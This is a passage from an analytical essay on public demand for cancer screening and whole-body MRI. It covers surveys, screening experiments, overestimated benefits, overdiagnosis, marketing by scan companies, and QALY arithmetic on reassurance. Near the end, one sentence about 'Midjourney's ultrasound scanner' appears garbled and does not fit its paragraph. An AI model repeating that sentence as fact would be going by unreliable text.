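| Britain, 2012 | 50–80 | 49% | 45% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 18+ | 65% | 75% |

Among British people aged 50 to 80 who gave a definite answer, the share who wanted a test for an untreatable cancer rose from 55% in 2012 to 77% in 2024. The share who wanted a test for a harmless cancer rose from 50% to 85%, even though more people had heard of such cancers by 2024. The 2024 respondents belonged to a paid online panel and were better educated than those of 2012, so the true rise may be smaller.

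Some of these answers are easier to defend than they look. A person with an untreatable cancer might want time to settle their affairs. They might also hope for a new drug. Dannhauser and colleagues cite a survey in which about 65% of adults believed that most cancers would be curable or manageable by 2050. The question about slow-growing cancer is ambiguous, because some people may have wanted to find out whether a tumour was harmless, which would be useful to know.

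Saying yes to an interviewer also doesn't commit anyone to taking the test. Waller and colleagues note that only 54% of people nationally were doing the bowel test at the time. Half of their respondents said they would want to know about an incurable cancer, but only about 7% of people at risk of Huntington's disease took the test for it.

### Telling people that the test saves no lives

Scherer, Valentine and colleagues (2018), in *A bias for action in cancer screening?*, described an imaginary new test to participants, for breast cancer in women and prostate cancer in men. They told participants that research had shown beyond question that the test neither lengthened life nor lowered the chance of dying of the cancer, and that it could miss dangerous cancers and lead to unnecessary treatment. The American Council on Science and Health reports the results for a nationally representative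 sample of 1,745 Americans aged 40 to 70. Of the half who read only this description, 51% wanted the test. The other half also read about the physical, emotional and financial harms, including bleeding, depression and death, and 34% of them still wanted it.

The list of harms reduced demand by a third, but a third of the participants still wanted a test that the researchers had described as harmful and useless.

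Hodson (2020), in *Cancer screening and accessibility bias*, ran a similar experiment online with 411 Americans, using numbers instead of a flat statement. Of every 1,000 people who took the test, 4 would die of "Cancer A" within five years, compared with 5 of every 1,000 who did not. In both groups, 2% would die of any cause. The test would also give 1% of those who took it a false alarm, and the follow-up could leave scars. Hodson calls this a harmful test, and 56% of the people who read about it accepted it.

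But accepting the test can be sensible. If the two figures of 2% are rounded, the test could still prevent one death per 1,000 people. At 8 years for each death avoided, the average person would gain 2.9 days of life and lose less than an hour to false alarms, counted at the 0.01 QALY each that modelers often use. The test is useless only if exactly 20 people in 1,000 die either way, which requires deaths from other causes to rise from 15 to 16. Scherer's experiment is better evidence of demand for a useless test, because its wording leaves less doubt that the test is useless.

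Hodson's other comparison is more informative. Some participants first read the same figures about "Disease A". Among people aged 40 or over, 30% accepted the test at first, and 49% accepted it after learning that the disease was a cancer. Of those who read "Cancer A" from the start, 55% accepted. Hodson argues that the word "cancer" brings such vivid associations to mind that people stop weighing the numbers. However, people under 40 showed no clear difference, and some participants may have taken the second question as a hint to change their answer.

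In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026) made the trade-off more explicit. They showed 1,018 people in the UK pairs of imaginary screening programmes, with the benefits and harms for 1,000 people over a lifetime, and asked them to choose one or decline both. About two thirds nearly always chose screening. The researchers' statistical model predicts that this group would take up a programme with harms and no benefits 76% to 92% of the time. About a quarter of participants weighed benefits against harms.

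The average weights in the model imply that participants would accept roughly 25 to 45 overdiagnosed people for each cancer death prevented. In the German mammography model, there were about five overdiagnosed people per death prevented, so someone with those weights should welcome mammograms even if they understand the figures. Demand also rises with test quality when the tests differ enough. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* predicts uptake of 47% for a test that prevents a tenth of deaths and misses a fifth of cancers, and 85% for one that prevents a quarter of deaths and misses a twentieth of cancers.

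### Overestimated benefits and what correction does

Outside experiments, people rarely hear that a test is useless, and most believe that screening works far better than it does. In a survey of 10,228 people in nine European countries, published in 2009, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked how many deaths screening prevents among 1,000 people. For mammography, 92% of women either overestimated the effect at least tenfold or did not know, and 89% of men did the same for PSA testing. People who read more health pamphlets were, if anything, slightly further off.

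The correct answer for mammography in that survey was about 1 in 1,000 over ten years. Some women may have been thinking of a lifetime of mammograms. Sroczynski and colleagues' model gives 12 in 1,000 for that, so an answer of 10 was not absurd. Answers of 50 or more were wrong however the women read the question.

Tammy Hoffmann and Chris Del Mar found the same tendency across medicine in a 2015 review of 35 studies of treatments, tests and screening. Most participants overestimated the benefit in 22 of the 34 comparisons where the reviewers could check for this, and most underestimated the harm in 10 of 15. If a patient overestimates the benefit tenfold, the expected gain they calculate will be too large by the same factor, even if they multiply correctly.

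If people wanted screening mainly because they overestimated its benefits, correcting them should lead many to decline it. Dannhauser and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Hersch and colleagues, in which women received a guide to breast screening either with or without figures on overdiagnosis. Women who received the figures knew more, and 74% of them intended to have a mammogram soon, compared with 87% of the others. Two years later, 55% of the women who received the figures had been screened, compared with 56% of the others.

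The correction therefore changed what women said much more than what they did. That doesn't make their attendance a mistake, because the guide described a test with a real benefit. The result suggests that a more accurate leaflet will not greatly reduce attendance, so health services have little reason to withhold the figures to protect it.

### Disbelief, action, reassurance and concern

Many of Scherer's participants did not believe that a cancer test might save no lives. Their doubt was a reasonable response to an odd request, since doctors have recommended screening for decades, guidelines change, and research rarely settles a question completely. A person who thinks there is a 10% chance that the researchers are wrong may still think the test is worth having.

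Disbelief can't explain all of the demand, though. Dennison and colleagues cite a finding that, of 877 people who accepted that an imaginary test saves no lives, 293 (33%) still wanted it. Scherer and colleagues found that worry about cancer, a wish for reassurance and a wish for health information each helped predict who wanted the test, even after they adjusted for beliefs about its benefits.

Scherer's interpretation, in Medical Xpress' *Patients prefer to have cancer screenings despite risks and warnings* (2018), is that people feel a strong need to do something about the threat of cancer. Psychologists use the term "action bias" for a preference for acting over waiting. The usual example is a goalkeeper who dives left or right at a penalty when staying in the middle would work better. It is hard to tell whether action bias explains screening, because a test is both an action and a source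 of information. Researchers could separate the two by offering a test whose result the patient will never see. Someone who only wants to act might accept it, but someone who wants reassurance would have no reason to.

Robin Hanson's theory that people buy care to show concern fits some purchases well, such as a scan that a wife books for her husband, but it fits answers to an anonymous survey less well, since nobody is watching. Attending screening may still send a signal, because 59% of Waller's respondents called people who skip it irresponsible. But among those aged 50 to 80 with an opinion, that share fell from 64% in 2012 to 39% in 2024, while demand for tests of doubtful value rose. If people mainly wanted to look responsible, demand should have fallen too. The samples differ too much for this comparison to refute Hanson's theory, but it doesn't support the theory either.

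Reassurance and the wish to know seem to better explain why people want a test that they accept saves no lives. Many more people take real tests, and for them, overestimating the benefit probably matters more. Other patients help to sustain that overestimate.

### Patients who believe a test saved them

After a mammogram finds a tumour, a woman may have surgery, recover and stay well whether the tumour was harmless or would have killed her. She can't tell which it was, and will probably say that the mammogram saved her life. In their book on screening, Angela Raffle and Muir Gray called this the popularity paradox: the more overdiagnosis a test causes, the more people believe they owe their lives to it.

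The hypothetical test for 10,000 people found 80 cancers and lengthened 20 lives. A more sensitive version that also found 100 harmless tumours would lengthen no more lives, but it would add 100 grateful patients ready to recommend the test to their friends. South Korea's thyroid scans produced tens of thousands of such patients a year.

In 2011 Gilbert Welch and Brittney Frankel estimated how often a woman with a screen-detected breast cancer is right to think that screening saved her. They divided the number of deaths that screening prevents by the number of cancers it finds:

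*chance that screening saved her = breast cancer deaths prevented ÷ cancers found by screening*

Out of 100,000 American women aged 50, mammograms will find cancer in 1,910 over the next ten years, and 990 of the 100,000 will die of breast cancer within 20 years. If screening has already cut those deaths by 20%, there would have been about 1,240 without it, so it saves about 250 women, or 13% of those whose cancer it finds. If screening cuts deaths by only 5%, it saves 3% of them. Welch and Frankel repeated the calculation for other ages and always got less than 25%.

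Estimates of overdiagnosis support the same conclusion. An independent British review, which Waller mentions in The Conversation, estimated that three women are overdiagnosed for each life saved. Even if only those four women believed that a mammogram had saved their lives, three of them would be wrong.

A survivor's story, however sincere, is therefore weak evidence that a test works. It also reaches more people than a trial report, because the survivor is someone's neighbour or colleague. People who regret being tested are harder to find, since overdiagnosed patients almost never learn that they were overdiagnosed.

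### Selling whole-body MRI

Sellers of whole-body MRI have no trial to cite, and much of their marketing appeals to feelings. Ray Moynihan and colleagues examined 11 Australian websites that promoted the scan to people without symptoms. *Magnetic lure of MRI scans* (Schwitzer, 2026) reports that they found 188 statements about potential benefits and 14 about potential harms. Five of the sites mentioned no harms, nine gave no evidence for their claims, and ten did not mention that professional bodies advise against the scan. Peace of mind and taking control of one's health were among the main themes. Moynihan and a co-author suggest that governments might ban advertising of unproven screening tests to the public.

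American companies make similar promises. When Prenuvo reached 100,000 scans in December 2024, it said the scans had saved numerous lives and given thousands of people peace of mind (Imaging Technology News, 2024). Demand has grown since, partly because of promotion on social media (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Whole-body MRI screenings gain popularity despite concerns from medical experts*, 2026). Fitnescity Health began selling scans across the United States in November 2026 for $995 to $2,995 (Imaging Technology News, *Fitnescity Health Offering Whole-Body MRI Nationwide*, 2026).

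In December 2026 Prenuvo presented a survey of people from its Hercules study, taken about 14 months after their scans. According to Imaging Technology News' *Research* (2026), 92.7% rated the scan's value highly and would have another, while 85.0% felt better emotionally or more motivated because of it. Seventeen people, or 7.7%, had worried about a finding that turned out not to be serious, and four of them thought the worry outweighed the benefit. Those figures imply about 220 respondents.

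The survey does show that few of these customers regret their scan. It also suggests that lasting distress over false alarms is uncommon, which agrees with the German studies. But the question about worry covered only findings that had turned out to be harmless, so it would miss someone still waiting for a repeat scan.

The survey cannot show that the scan improved anyone's health. Even using Alexander's optimistic figure of 8 in 1,000, fewer than two of the 220 respondents would live longer because of the scan, yet about 205 called it highly valuable. Nearly all of them must have valued something else or believed in a benefit they did not receive. An overdiagnosed customer would probably be among the most satisfied. A serious harm affecting one customer in 1,000 would probably not appear in a group this small.

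People also report high satisfaction with very different tests. In Schwartz and colleagues' survey, 38% of the Americans had experienced a false positive, and more than 40% of those described it as very scary or the scariest time of their lives. Even so, 98% were glad they had taken the test. Dannhauser and colleagues cite a study in which 97.1% of people were satisfied with a blood test for many cancers, a kind of test that nobody has shown to save lives. People would probably also be satisfied with a test that wrongly told everyone they were healthy, at least at first.

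### Whether bought reassurance counts

The calculation already deducts QALYs for the anxiety that testing causes, so it should also count relief as a benefit. Leaving relief out would treat a calmer year as worthless, which is hard to justify.

In Alexander's figures, 680 of 1,000 people get a clear scan, and the harms and lost time come to 6.9 QALYs. A free scan that lengthened nobody's life would therefore break even if each clear result brought relief worth 3.7 healthy days. That much relief is about equal to what Alexander deducts for the anxiety of an uncertain result, so it isn't far-fetched.

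The answer changes if people have to pay for the scan. If 2 people in 1,000 benefit, a clear result would have to be worth about 14 healthy days for the scan to cost $100,000 per QALY. That seems too high for most people, though some very anxious buyers may get that much from it. The scanned Germans reported no better quality of life than unscanned ones two and a half years later, so any relief had either faded or been too small to measure.

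The relief may also depend partly on a misunderstanding. Prenuvo's page *Clinical mission* advertises that about 99.8% of customers who did not need a biopsy had no cancer diagnosis in the following year. That figure is high largely because most healthy people are very unlikely to have cancer before any test. In the invented example, a clear result raised the chance of being free of cancer from 99% to 99.8%. Customers who understand this may feel less relieved, while others may put so much trust in a clear scan that they ignore a later symptom.

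Relief is also worth less if the seller caused the worry. A man who starts worrying about his pancreas because of an advertisement, then pays $2,500 for a scan that reassures him, ends up about as calm as he was before the advertisement, with less money. For people who were already worried, there may be cheaper remedies. Scherer suggests that doctors talk to patients directly about their anxiety and their wish for reassurance. Before paying for the scan, a public health system should compare it with that conversation, but private buyers are free to spend their own money on peace of mind.

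Alexander's calculation is most favorable for a rich buyer who is immune to worry and needless treatment, but in the Astral Codex Ten post he doubts many people who describe themselves this way. Some told him they would never have a procedure that most experts consider unnecessary without first studying the evidence. The same people said they would definitely use Midjourney's ultrasound scanner, which most experts consider unnecessary, and most of them had read no radiology papers about it. He worries less about frightened patients than about clever ones whose expensive private doctor is paid per procedure and presents an operation as a victory over the medical establishment.

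Alexander offers this as a psychiatrist's impression and has no data on how often it happens. But by his own figures, being wrong about overtreatment does much more harm than being wrong about worry. Anxiety takes an average of 0.0032 QALY, or just over a day, from each person scanned, so a buyer who really is immune to it gains little from that immunity. After subtracting the harms and the lost time, the rich buyer's net gain is 0.0251 QALY. A 1-in-100 chance of being talked into an operation that takes away 3 QALYs would more than cancel that gain. If only 2 people in 1,000 benefit from the scan, a chance of about 1 in 2,700 would be enough to cancel it.
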